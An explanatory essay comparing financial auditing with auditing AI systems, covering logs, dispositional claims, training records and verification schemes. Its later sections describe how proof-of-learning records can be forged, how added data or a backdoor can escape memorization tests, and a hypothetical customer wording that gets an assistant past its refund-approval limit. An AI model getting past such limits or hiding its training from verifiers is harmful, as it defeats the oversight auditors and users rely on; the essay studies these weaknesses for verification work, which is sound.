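# Auditing AI behavior without a transaction ledger

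## What does a ledger let a financial auditor do?

An auditor examines someone else's claims for the benefit of people who have to rely on them. In a financial audit, those claims are a company's financial statements, which report what it owns, what it owes and what it earned over the year. Auditors cannot watch everything the company does during that year, so they work largely from records. The main record is the ledger, a complete, ordered record of the company's transactions that its accountants use to prepare the statements.

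AI developers also make claims about what a system did, how they built it, and what it would do in new situations. Outsiders would like to check these claims, and people now call such checks "audits" too. But no AI system comes with a ledger of its behavior, and how much that matters depends on what a ledger contributes to an audit.

### From invoice to financial statement

Bookkeeping begins with source documents, the paper or electronic records created as a transaction happens, such as a customer's order, the dispatch note the warehouse fills in when goods go out, the invoice and the bank's notice of a payment. A bookkeeper uses these documents to make entries in the ledger, which has an account for each kind of thing the company tracks, such as cash, sales, money customers owe (receivables) and money the company owes its suppliers (payables).

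In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction is recorded in at least two accounts, with equal amounts entered as debits and credits, so total debits must equal total credits across the ledger. A debit increases an asset account, such as cash or receivables, and reduces the sales account; a credit does the opposite. At the end of the year, accountants list the balance of every account and check that total debit balances equal total credit balances. They then group the balances into statements, with assets and liabilities on the balance sheet and sales and expenses in the income statement.

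Suppose a small wholesaler's customers owe it $100,000 at the start of the year. During the year, it sells goods for $500,000 on credit and collects $450,000.

| Event | Debit | Credit | Receivables afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | | 100 |
| Sales on credit | Receivables 500 | Sales 500 | 600 |
| Cash from customers | Cash 450 | Receivables 450 | 150 |

If a wholesaler's customers owe it 100 at the start of the year, and it then sells 500 on credit and collects 450 in cash, its closing receivables balance must be 150. To report 170, management would have to change the opening balance, the sales or the cash. But the opening balance must agree with last year's audited statements, the cash with the bank's records, and the sales with the goods that left the warehouse. A closed record lists every item in a defined population and has totals that must agree with figures held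 independently. The wholesaler's receivables account comes close to being one.

Checking that debits equal credits catches some clerical errors, but it doesn't show whether the ledger matches what happened. If the bookkeeper invents a sale of 30, debiting receivables and crediting sales, both totals rise by 30 and the ledger still balances. It also balances if the bookkeeper forgets to record a sale.

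### Testing the 150

When management reports receivables of 150, it implicitly makes several claims, which auditors call assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sorts them into five categories in *AS 1105*, its current standard on audit evidence. For receivables, existence or occurrence means that customers owe the money and that the recorded sales took place. Completeness means that no sale is missing. Valuation or allocation concerns the amounts, including whether the customers are likely to pay. Rights and obligations concerns who owns the receivables, since a company can sell them to a bank. Presentation and disclosure covers how the financial statements classify and describe the figure.

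No single test covers all five. In vouching, the auditor picks entries from the receivables account, such as a sale of 12 on November 3, and looks for the supporting invoice, signed dispatch note and customer's order. If there are none, the sale may never have happened. Vouching therefore tests occurrence. It cannot find a sale that nobody entered, because the auditor picks only from entries already in the ledger.

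To find sales missing from the ledger, the auditor starts with the documents and looks for the matching entries, which is called tracing. Suppose the wholesaler's dispatch notes carry preprinted numbers and the warehouse used 2001 to 2400 during the year. The auditor picks forty of them and looks for each sale in the ledger. Note 2317 records goods worth 20 going out to a customer on December 28, but there is no invoice or ledger entry for them. True sales were therefore 520 and customers owe 170, but the ledger balanced even though it showed them owing only 150.

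The preprinted numbers matter as much as the notes. If someone had torn up note 2317 to hide the sale, the auditor would have had to ask why the numbers jumped from 2316 to 2318. If the goods had left with no note at all, a stock count would have found fewer goods than the stock records showed. To check that records are complete, an auditor always needs a list or quantity that does not depend on the bookkeeper remembering to make the entry.

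ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, makes the same point about the direction of a test. Its Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), uses debts to suppliers as the example. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated these debts can test the recorded ones. If the auditor suspects understatement, testing the recorded debts doesn't help, and the auditor should look instead at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and records of deliveries with no matching invoice.

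The auditor can also check cash through a reconciliation, which compares two separately kept records of the same events and explains every difference. The wholesaler's ledger has receipts from customers of 450, but the bank statement for the year has only 438. The missing 12 is a check that arrived on December 30 and cleared on January 3, which the auditor can see in the January statement. Timing explains most such differences, and one that nobody can explain is an error or fraud. The reconciliation tests whether the cash exists and, because of double entry, whether the company was right to take 450 off what its customers owed. It can also reveal an omission. Once the customer behind note 2317 pays, the bank has a receipt of 20 that matches nothing in the ledger.

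Finally, the auditor can write to customers and ask what each owed on December 31. This is called confirmation, and the customers must reply directly to the auditor. Their replies are good evidence that a debt exists but poor evidence of valuation, since a customer can agree that it owes 40 and be unable to pay. They are also poor evidence of completeness, because the auditor usually draws the list of customers from the ledger, and a customer whose balance is too low has little reason to complain. IAASA notes that documents on collections after the year-end can support both existence and valuation, though not necessarily cutoff (which year a sale belongs to).

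### What counts as evidence, and how much

The PCAOB defines audit evidence as all the information, from any source, that an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion. This includes information that contradicts management as well as information that supports it. ISA 500 has nearly the same definition, and its guidance adds that missing information can also be evidence, such as when management refuses to provide a written statement the auditor requested.

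Almost anything can count as evidence under this broad definition, so much depends on the criteria for judging it. Both standards distinguish the quantity of evidence, which they call sufficiency, from its quality, which they call appropriateness. Quality has two parts, relevance and reliability. Under *AS 1105*, a larger amount of one type of evidence cannot make up for that type's poor quality.

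Relevance is how closely a piece of evidence bears on the assertion being tested. It depends on whether the procedure tests the assertion directly, whether it looks for overstatement or understatement, its timing, and its level of detail. A customer's confirmation from June is of limited relevance to a December balance. A correct total for all customers may hide two errors that cancel out.

The reliability of audit evidence depends on its source, its nature and the circumstances in which the auditor got it. The PCAOB generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company above evidence from inside the company alone, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. It also considers the company's own information more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, meaning routines that prevent or catch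 errors and tampering. IAASA adds that written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence, so minutes taken at a meeting are better than a later spoken account of it. It also notes that all of these rankings have important exceptions. For example, an outside source may not know much about the matter.

Independent sources rank first partly because the company has a stake in the answer. They would still be more useful if the company were honest but had a careless bookkeeper, because agreement between two records is informative to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one reported balance in ten is false, and that true balances always come with matching documents. If a company that reports a false balance can produce a matching document of its own eight times in ten, finding the match lowers the chance that the balance is false only from 10 percent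 to about 8 percent. If a bank would confirm a false balance only two times in a hundred, its confirmation lowers the chance from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent.

How evidence reaches the auditor matters as well as where it originated. A bank statement that the bank sends to the auditor is different evidence from a copy on the client's server, which someone could have edited. Under a recent addition to *AS 1105*, when a company gives the auditor electronic information that it received from an outside source, the auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that would have prevented a change. According to the PCAOB (2025), the rule applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Similarly, an auditor who uses a report that the company produced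 must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them.

Both standards list the same seven procedures for gathering evidence, including confirmation, described above. Vouching and tracing are forms of inspection, which means examining records or physical assets. Observation means watching others carry out a process. Both standards caution that it covers only the moment of watching and that people may behave differently because the auditor is there. Inquiry means asking people who should know, and it is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about an assertion. Recalculation means checking the arithmetic.

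Reperformance goes further than recalculation because the auditor independently repeats a procedure or control that the company's staff originally carried out. For instance, the auditor might redo the year-end bank reconciliation from the two underlying records and see whether the same differences appear. It is harder to say whether re-running an AI model counts as reperformance in this sense. The last of the seven, the analytical procedure, tests whether figures are plausible in relation to one another. The wholesaler's receivables of 150 on sales of 500 equal about 110 days of sales. If customers normally pay within 60 days, the auditor would ask the company to explain the difference.

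Auditors rarely test everything. *AS 1105* allows them to examine every item in an account, select particular items such as the largest or the strangest, or take a sample. Only a sample supports a conclusion about the items nobody examined. The ledger provides the full list from which to draw that sample. If 2 sales out of a random 60 are wrong, the auditor can estimate how many of the year's 4,000 sales are wrong. Without the ledger, the auditor would not know what set of sales the sample represented.

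The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standard ISA 500, approved a draft revision in June 2026 and, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), is taking comments until December 15. The draft contains stricter requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, and a new definition of audit evidence, which the board's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) presents as a response to "today's digital environment". Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the last quarter of 2027. Until then, the existing criteria apply.

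### Wirecard's missing cash

A company's employees or programs make every entry in its ledger, so the ledger is another, very detailed claim by the party under audit. The case of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, shows how an audit can fail when the records supporting a ledger come from people who share the company's interest in it.

Wirecard reported large revenues from card payments in Asia that partner firms supposedly processed on its behalf. Double-entry bookkeeping requires a matching entry for revenue, and Wirecard listed €1.9 billion in cash in trust accounts at Asian banks among its assets. That was around a quarter of its balance sheet total, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. Wirecard's auditor, the accounting firm EY, had regularly approved its accounts.

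After allegations of fraud, Wirecard hired a second firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. KPMG could not establish that the partner business of 2016 to 2018 had existed. According to the NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*, KPMG lacked original documents such as bank records, and the outside firms that held the transaction data did not cooperate. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), however, maintained that auditors had verified the revenues to the standard of an annual audit, and cited contracts, invoices, statements of account, and balance confirmations from the partners and trustees.

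This long list of documents offered little independent corroboration, because the partners were the firms whose business was in doubt. A special investigator for the German parliament later concluded that EY appeared to have checked the revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from those partners and the trustee. According to the investigator's report, quoted in the Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, inconsistencies in the documents could have raised the alarm.

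Answers from the banks themselves quickly discredited Wirecard's claim to hold €1.9 billion. In June 2020, EY identified what a Wirecard statement called "spurious balance confirmations" (DW, *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing*). Two banks had told EY that they could not match the account numbers to any account (*Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing*, 2020). The governor of the Philippine central bank then announced that both banks denied ever having had Wirecard as a client and that, on first reports, no money had entered the country. Within days, Wirecard conceded that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist (DW, *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*). OCBC, a bank in Singapore, also said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever held an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

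EY said in its defense that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, of a kind that even the most robust audit might miss. This defense has some merit. *AS 1105* does not require auditors to be experts in spotting forged documents, and a well-forged confirmation can deceive an auditor who has no reason to doubt it. But confirmation is meant to get a direct answer from someone in a position to know, and a partner's statement about its own business is a weak substitute for a bank's statement about a bank account. Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), found breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits. It fined the firm €500,000, fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each, and barred the firm from new audits of public-interest companies for two years. The regulator could not legally name the firm, but The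 Independent identified it as EY's German arm.

The criminal case is still open. The presiding judge in Munich said in September 2026 that nothing indicated the partner business had ever existed (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*). Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that the business was real and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

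Whoever turns out to be guilty, Wirecard's ledger was useless as proof that the money existed. But it listed a definite amount in particular accounts at identifiable banks, so the auditor could ask an outsider whether the money was there and get a clear no. A ledger is useful because its entries are specific enough to check against records the company doesn't control. If nobody checks those records, a false ledger can look much like a true one.

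### Some terms for AI systems

An auditor of an AI system works with different objects from a financial auditor. The model at the center of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. A program runs the model on large amounts of data and adjusts the weights little by little so that the model's outputs score better on some measure, such as predicting the next word or earning good marks from a grader. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The model that customers use is one of these checkpoints or a later modification of one.

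A prompt is the text given to a model, which usually includes the developer's instructions as well as the user's question. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one, generally with some randomness. This is called sampling, and it means the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, so that its outputs become actions. A transcript is the stored record of one run or conversation. It includes the inputs, outputs, tool calls and, if the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model writes before answering. An evaluation tests a model with a set of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring the results.

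## Why does an AI model's behavior leave no closed record?

Suppose the wholesaler puts an AI assistant on its website that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds through the company's payment system. Its prompt instructs it to get a staff member's approval for any refund above $200, but the payment system doesn't enforce the limit. The company could make three kinds of claim about this assistant, and an auditor would need different records to check each one.

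| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical: what the system did in a stated period | In November, the assistant issued no refund above $200 without approval. | A complete deployment log for November (the stored record of the assistant's use, with the settings then in force) and the record of approvals |
| Process: how people trained, tested, approved or ran the system | Before launch, staff tested the assistant on 1,000 refund requests and the head of sales approved the results. | Dated test results, the version tested and the signed approval |
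| Dispositional: what the system would do, including on inputs it has not yet met | The assistant will not issue a refund above $200 without approval, however a customer words the request. | No record of the past, though logs and tests are evidence for or against it |

These kinds of claims are easy to confuse. "The assistant doesn't issue large refunds without approval" could be a report of what it did in November or a promise about what it will do for any customer who writes in. The process claim could be true even if the other two are false, because an assistant can pass 1,000 tests and fail on the next request.

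*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, defines AI auditing as a structured assessment of an entity's "past or present behaviour" against set standards. This definition suits claims about history and process well. But many of the audits it reviews test how a system's outputs vary with its inputs, and people usually want such tests because they care what the system will do next. Mökander also warns that the comparison with financial auditing "only goes so far", and it fails in at least five places.

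### How behavior differs from accounts

Behavior does not have to satisfy any equation like the one that fixed the wholesaler's closing receivables. If the assistant had 40,000 conversations in November and someone deletes 30 of them from the log, no balance elsewhere comes out wrong, because the content of one conversation does not follow from the others. If the company has a separate count, perhaps from a supplier that bills per conversation, it would show that 30 were missing, but not what the assistant wrote in them.

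An AI model's behavior also has no counterparty who reliably keeps a matching record. When the wholesaler sells on credit, the customer's books should include the debt, and the bank later records the payment. Someone who chats with an assistant usually keeps no record of the conversation and has no duty to. Refunds are a partial exception because the money leaves the company's bank account, so an auditor could compare the log with the bank statement and find any refund missing from the log. But the bank statement doesn't include refunds the assistant wrongly refused or bad advice it gave about returning goods.

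The populations also differ. At the end of the year, the wholesaler's 4,000 sales are a fixed list from which an auditor can draw a random sample. The dispositional claim covers every message a customer might send, and nobody can draw a random sample from messages that customers have not written yet. There are also far more possible messages than sales, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of just 20. Size alone isn't the obstacle, though, because a random sample of 60 is about as informative about four million sales as about 4,000.

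Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 of November's conversations at random and finds no unapproved refund above $200. If a proportion *p* of all the conversations contained one, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which drops below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 0.001. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 November conversations, or 40 in all, contained such a refund. But if a customer discovers in December that a certain wording gets around the limit and posts it on a forum, the rate could jump without any change to the model. The company could prevent this by making the payment system block large refunds that lack an approval. An auditor could then check the limit by reading ordinary software code, but there is no equally simple way to block misleading advice.

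A fourth difference is that the weights store the result of training but not the reasons for it. In ordinary training, each step changes the weights slightly, so the final weights equal the starting weights plus all the changes. This is a little like the receivables account, and a developer that stored every change could check the sum. However, an invoice can explain the event behind an entry in receivables, while a change to a weight is a number that the training program computes from a batch of examples. That number does not correspond to a rule such as "get approval above $200", and the finished weights do not include a list of the changes.

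Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* about how developers could substantiate their claims. They described how hard it is to verify claims about systems that make predictions without explanations or any view of their inner workings. They expected interpretability, the study of how and why a model works, to become a key part of audits where human rights or welfare are at stake, but noted that researchers had not agreed on what the term means.

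Finally, sampling makes outputs random, whereas adding up an invoice twice should give the same total. Suppose the assistant has a 99 percent chance of refusing a certain request for a $300 refund and a 1 percent chance of granting it. A log with one refusal would be accurate but would give the auditor almost no evidence of the risk. If 500 customers sent that message, the chance of at least one unapproved refund would be over 99 percent. The log contains only the outputs that were sampled, but a claim about how the assistant tends to behave depends on the probabilities of all its possible outputs. An auditor with the same model and settings could estimate those probabilities by running the message many times.

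### Three kinds of absence

People who complain that an AI system has no ledger may mean that nobody kept a record, or that somebody kept one but cannot show that it is complete. They may also want to know something that no record of the past could settle.

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked "traceable logs" of the steps taken in defining a problem and in designing, developing and operating a system. They proposed audit trails, comparing them to the flight data recorders on commercial aircraft, and recommended that standards bodies work out requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. Other industries, including nuclear power, already had such requirements in safety standards such as IEC 61508. AI developers could already record code changes, training runs and all of a model's outputs, as they pointed out, but there was no standard for which records to keep.

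Keeping records has since become easier. Today's assistants work largely in text, and the software generally has to give the model the conversation so far at each step. A transcript therefore exists while the assistant is running, and the company only has to save it. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, includes requirements for technical documentation and for archiving logs (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). But an amendment has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, including logging, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

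Practice seems to have improved less than the law. Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and a lack of effective logging among the obstacles to AI audits. They also report that developers often consider documentation optional because the industry moves so fast. But most of the studies they cite on this point date from 2020 to 2022, so the findings may be out of date for large developers.

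Better logging fixes this kind of absence, but only from the day it starts. If the wholesaler begins saving every transcript on November 1, the auditor will have transcripts to examine for November but not for October.

Completeness is harder to check. Suppose the company gives the auditor 40,000 transcripts and says they are all of November's conversations. The auditor can vouch the refunds in them against the bank statement, but that won't reveal a conversation that never entered the log. Better logging can help here too, by numbering each conversation as it begins, like the preprinted dispatch notes, and by making later deletions visible. Neither measure catches a conversation that bypassed the logging software. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on another machine without adding an entry to the log. Goods that leave a warehouse reduce the stock, but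 running a model uses up little besides computing time that anyone could count afterwards.

Reports of AI failures have the same weakness. When a developer publishes a list of its incidents, outsiders learn only that it found and admitted those incidents. Brundage and colleagues observe that showing the list was complete would take additional mechanisms.

Even if the November log is complete and settles what the assistant did that month, the auditor still does not know whether the assistant would have refused a wording that nobody tried in November, or whether it will refuse that wording in January. More logs would provide more evidence. A long record without unapproved refunds makes a common fault unlikely, and a single unapproved refund would disprove the claim that the assistant never issues them. But any log covers only the messages that customers sent, so it cannot record how the assistant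 would have responded to others.

### Auditors already test forecasts

Financial statements also contain claims about the future, and auditors test them. For example, some accounting standards now use expected credit loss models for loans, as IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* on its revised standard for auditing estimates explains. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, expects borrowers to default on 4 percent of it, and expects to lose half of the amount in default. Its expected loss is 100 × 0.04 × 0.5, or $2 million. The bank enters this figure in its ledger, but has no invoice or bank statement to match it, because the losses have not happened.

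ISA 540 is the auditing standard for such estimates. Companies have to estimate an amount when they cannot observe it directly, and the resulting uncertainty reflects limits in knowledge or data, according to IAASA's *Exposure Draft Proposed ISA 540 (Revised July 2018)* (2018). IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, a flowchart of the requirements, shows three ways to test an estimate. Auditors can look at events up to the date of the audit report, such as borrowers missing payments in January. They can test how management arrived at the figure, including its method, assumptions, data and any signs of bias. Or they can work out their own figure or range, which may include only amounts that are reasonable and supported by enough evidence. In every case, they must not design their tests to favor evidence that agrees with management.

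All three methods would work, though imperfectly, for the wholesaler's assistant. An auditor could watch what it does in the weeks after launch, examine how staff chose and scored the 1,000 test requests, or write new requests and run them. So the objection refutes the view that an auditor needs a matching record for every claim. Even without a ledger, an auditor can check claims about how a model tends to behave.

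A model's future behavior is less like an accounting estimate than the objection implies. The bank's existing loans are a closed list, so the auditor can check that the calculation includes all of them. The estimate also has an outcome, which ICAEW, a British accountancy body, defines as the actual amount that results once the event or condition is resolved. After borrowers have repaid or failed to repay, the auditor can compare the bank's $2 million estimate with what it actually lost.

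Such comparisons have their own difficulties. IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026), a survey on how the standard works in practice, includes a question on whether changes in economic conditions make earlier estimates less comparable. It also notes that before the revision, inspectors had repeatedly criticized audit work on estimates. Still, the bank's forecasts build up a track record.

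The claim that a model will refuse unapproved refunds "however a customer words the request" never has a closed record, because one unapproved refund would disprove it but no number of correct refusals would prove it. The company could instead forecast that fewer than 5 in 10,000 conversations in January will lead to an unapproved refund above $200. On February 1, the forecast becomes a claim about the past, and a complete log can settle it. After a year of such forecasts, an auditor would have some idea of how far to trust the next one.

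The forecast is narrower than the original promise, though, and its track record would be a less reliable guide than the bank's. Some users will search for wordings that get past the assistant's instructions, whereas few borrowers default because they have studied the bank's loss model. Updating the AI model would also make the earlier months less relevant.

### Is the missing ledger a stage of development?

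Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in "Making Things Auditable" (1996) that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase Verma and colleagues quote in their discussion of AI. In his view, institutions negotiate what counts as acceptable knowledge, and organizations then change themselves to produce it. This is a more basic challenge to the idea that some things have good records and others don't. AI might lack a ledger only because the institutions for auditing it are young.

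Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes how staff turn their activity into simple, standardized traces, such as checklist entries, which the organization then combines into an account of its performance. British universities now have to report on the social and economic impact of their research, and seafood companies use digital records to trace a catch to the point of harvest. Financial auditing had to develop too. The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, because early auditors examined spoken accounts. Mökander dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors.

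Power's argument works well for records that nobody kept, and partly for records that nobody can show to be complete. Customers and banks keep matching records because they have legal and commercial reasons to. A government could similarly require the companies that rent out computers for AI to keep their own count of model runs, which would give auditors an independent total. But the argument doesn't extend to messages that customers have yet to write, because no institution can list them.

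The evidence for a broader version of the argument also has a problem. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power acknowledges the criticism that his earlier work tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which here means choosing cases where auditing had already spread. Those cases show that institutions can make many things auditable, but not that everything is auditable. Power himself is doubtful about AI. In *Auditability in the digital age* (2026), which he describes as a set of provocations, he writes that the algorithms in companies' systems "remain beyond auditability and human comprehension".

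Power also argues that an entry in an audit trail is never simply "what happened", because someone has redescribed an action to suit a purpose. An entry marked "approved" in the wholesaler's log might mean that an employee read the request carefully, or that they clicked through fifty requests in a minute. People can come to accept figures as facts whether or not they are accurate. His work suggests that if nobody can verify that the assistant will respect the limit however customers word their requests, a standards body might settle for checking that it passed 1,000 standard tests. A statement that it passed is a claim about process, but customers could easily take it as a promise about behavior.

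In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) raise a related concern about audits under the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulate online platforms. They warn that traditional auditors' preference for standardization could crush more ambitious research and technical projects, and that complicated subcontracting and tight timelines could dilute them.

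## Can training logs and data provenance records explain what a model does?

A model's behavior comes from training, so its training records are an obvious place to look for an explanation. They resemble a ledger more than most AI records do, because the weights build up step by step, like the balance of the receivables account. An auditor would want to know whether the records are accurate and, if so, how much of the model's behavior they explain.

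### What a training record contains

Suppose the wholesaler fine-tuned an existing model, meaning that it trained the model further on a small set of its own examples, in this case 6,000 past conversations between customers and staff. The model's original developer had already pretrained it, which means training it to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The developer probably also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

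*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging a model's whole life cycle and lists the records each stage should produce. For pretraining, these include the source of each part of the data, how the developer collected it and under what license, the rules for removing duplicates and unwanted text, the resulting version of the dataset, and enough of the configuration to repeat the run. The record should also cover the test results that justified a release and the decisions of people who approved the run or waived a rule for a data source. If people ranked the model's answers, the developer should record where the rankings came from and which reward model it trained on them. A reward model is a second model that predicts how people would score an answer.

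Training software can also plot the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data, and the reward its answers receive. A sudden jump in either may help an engineer find a corrupted batch or a broken grader. But the reward curve can look much the same whether the model is getting better at its task or has found a trick that the grader scores highly.

Outsiders usually see much less. Developers publish model cards and datasheets, which describe a model or dataset at the time of release, and Ojewale and colleagues note that staff often compile them by hand from internal notes. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, providers report the main datasets, the most heavily scraped domains, any use of customers' data or AI-generated data, and their measures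 on copyright and illegal content. They give amounts only in broad ranges and do not have to list individual works. An auditor could not use such a summary to find which examples taught a model to give refunds, though a newspaper could learn from it that a developer had scraped its site.

Some provenance records are harder to alter. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains a model on a developer's behalf and produces a signed "bill of materials" with hashes of the files involved. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash, so anyone who has the dataset can check that it is the one the platform recorded. However, the prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, and a matching hash doesn't show that the data were good.

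### Proving that certain data produced certain weights

A developer could publish one dataset and train on another. An auditor could check by repeating the whole training run, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Even then, the weights wouldn't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

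Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of the run:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records which examples it used at each step, a hash of those examples, and the settings.
2. The developer encrypts and signs this record, and can timestamp it so that nobody else can claim to have published it first.
3. A verifier checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
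4. The verifier finds the stretches of training in which the weights moved furthest, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the *k* steps. The new weights *W*′ must be close to the saved weights *W*, so that the distance *d*(*W*′, *W*) is no more than a tolerance *δ*.

The main purpose was to settle who owns a model. A thief might have the final weights but not the checkpoints saved during training, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking those checkpoints would take at least as much computation as honest training.

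Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) showed how to fake a record with much less computation. The forger starts with the final weights, invents checkpoints that approach them in tiny steps, and alters the training examples so that training on them barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints, the weights stay close to the first. Because the two checkpoints are also close to each other, the result falls within the tolerance.

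Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with loose settings, which a verifier could tighten. But they also built attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. One weakness was that the verifier checked only selected updates, so a forger who knew the selection rule could steer it towards particular stretches of training. A financial auditor who examines only the largest items runs a similar risk. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version of proof-of-learning would require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

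A log could also pass these checks and still list the wrong data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses "forgeability", which means replacing some training examples in a log with others that produce almost the same changes to the weights. If this worked on large models, a developer that had trained on a pirated book could present a convincing log that omits the book.

Choi and colleagues tried to prove which data a model had learned from. In their scheme, a hash of the dataset determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing even one character of the dataset produces a completely different order, so a developer can't easily train a model first and then search for an innocuous dataset that fits it.

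They also used the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measured

memorization(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text held out of training − loss on *d*.

On average, this is highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on *d*, and then fades. A verifier can use it to test whether each stretch of training included the data listed for it. The main experiment used a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (weights), trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 1,000. Running the new tests on 1 percent of the data would take an estimated 1.3 percent or so of the computation used for the original training.

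| What the developer does | Does the memorization test catch it? | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | Yes | The weights jump at the join |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | Yes | Loss on held-out text can look normal |
| Leaves out data that the log lists | Yes, even in fairly small amounts | Repeating the stretch can confirm it |
| Adds data that the log omits | No | Repeating the affected stretch can reveal it |

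The last row is the completeness problem again, because the memorization test, like vouching, starts from entries in the log. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal unlisted data, but only if the verifier picks the right stretch. If a developer hid extra data in one of the 18 stretches, repeating two at random would find it one time in nine.

Large additions of data also cause a suspicious jump in the weights, but Choi and colleagues acknowledged that modest additions in a few stretches of training would go undetected. Their method therefore could not detect a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger that someone can plant with a small amount of data. It also did not cover reinforcement learning, because the data used there are not known in advance.

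All of these methods check a run that the developer has disclosed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to find undisclosed runs. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and developers would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask for a training record to match each snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. The list of chips would serve the same purpose as the warehouse's numbered dispatch notes. But many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and the scheme did not cover small runs, such as the wholesaler's fine-tuning.

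### Where verification stands in 2026

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote that no technical means existed to check developers' claims about training the most advanced models, and that enforcement depended on what developers reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility review from April 2026, likewise lists proof-of-learning among the methods that still need research and development.

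Verification of smaller models has made more progress. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At every update, the system records a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. It links the entries so that altering one breaks the chain, and it repeats a random 1 percent of the updates as a check. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19 percent. The system almost always caught undeclared, missing and swapped data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model.

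Repeating 1 percent of updates is effective against widespread cheating. If 300 updates were false and each had an independent 1 percent chance of being checked, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. But the chance of missing a single false update would be 99 percent. The practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot tamper with it.

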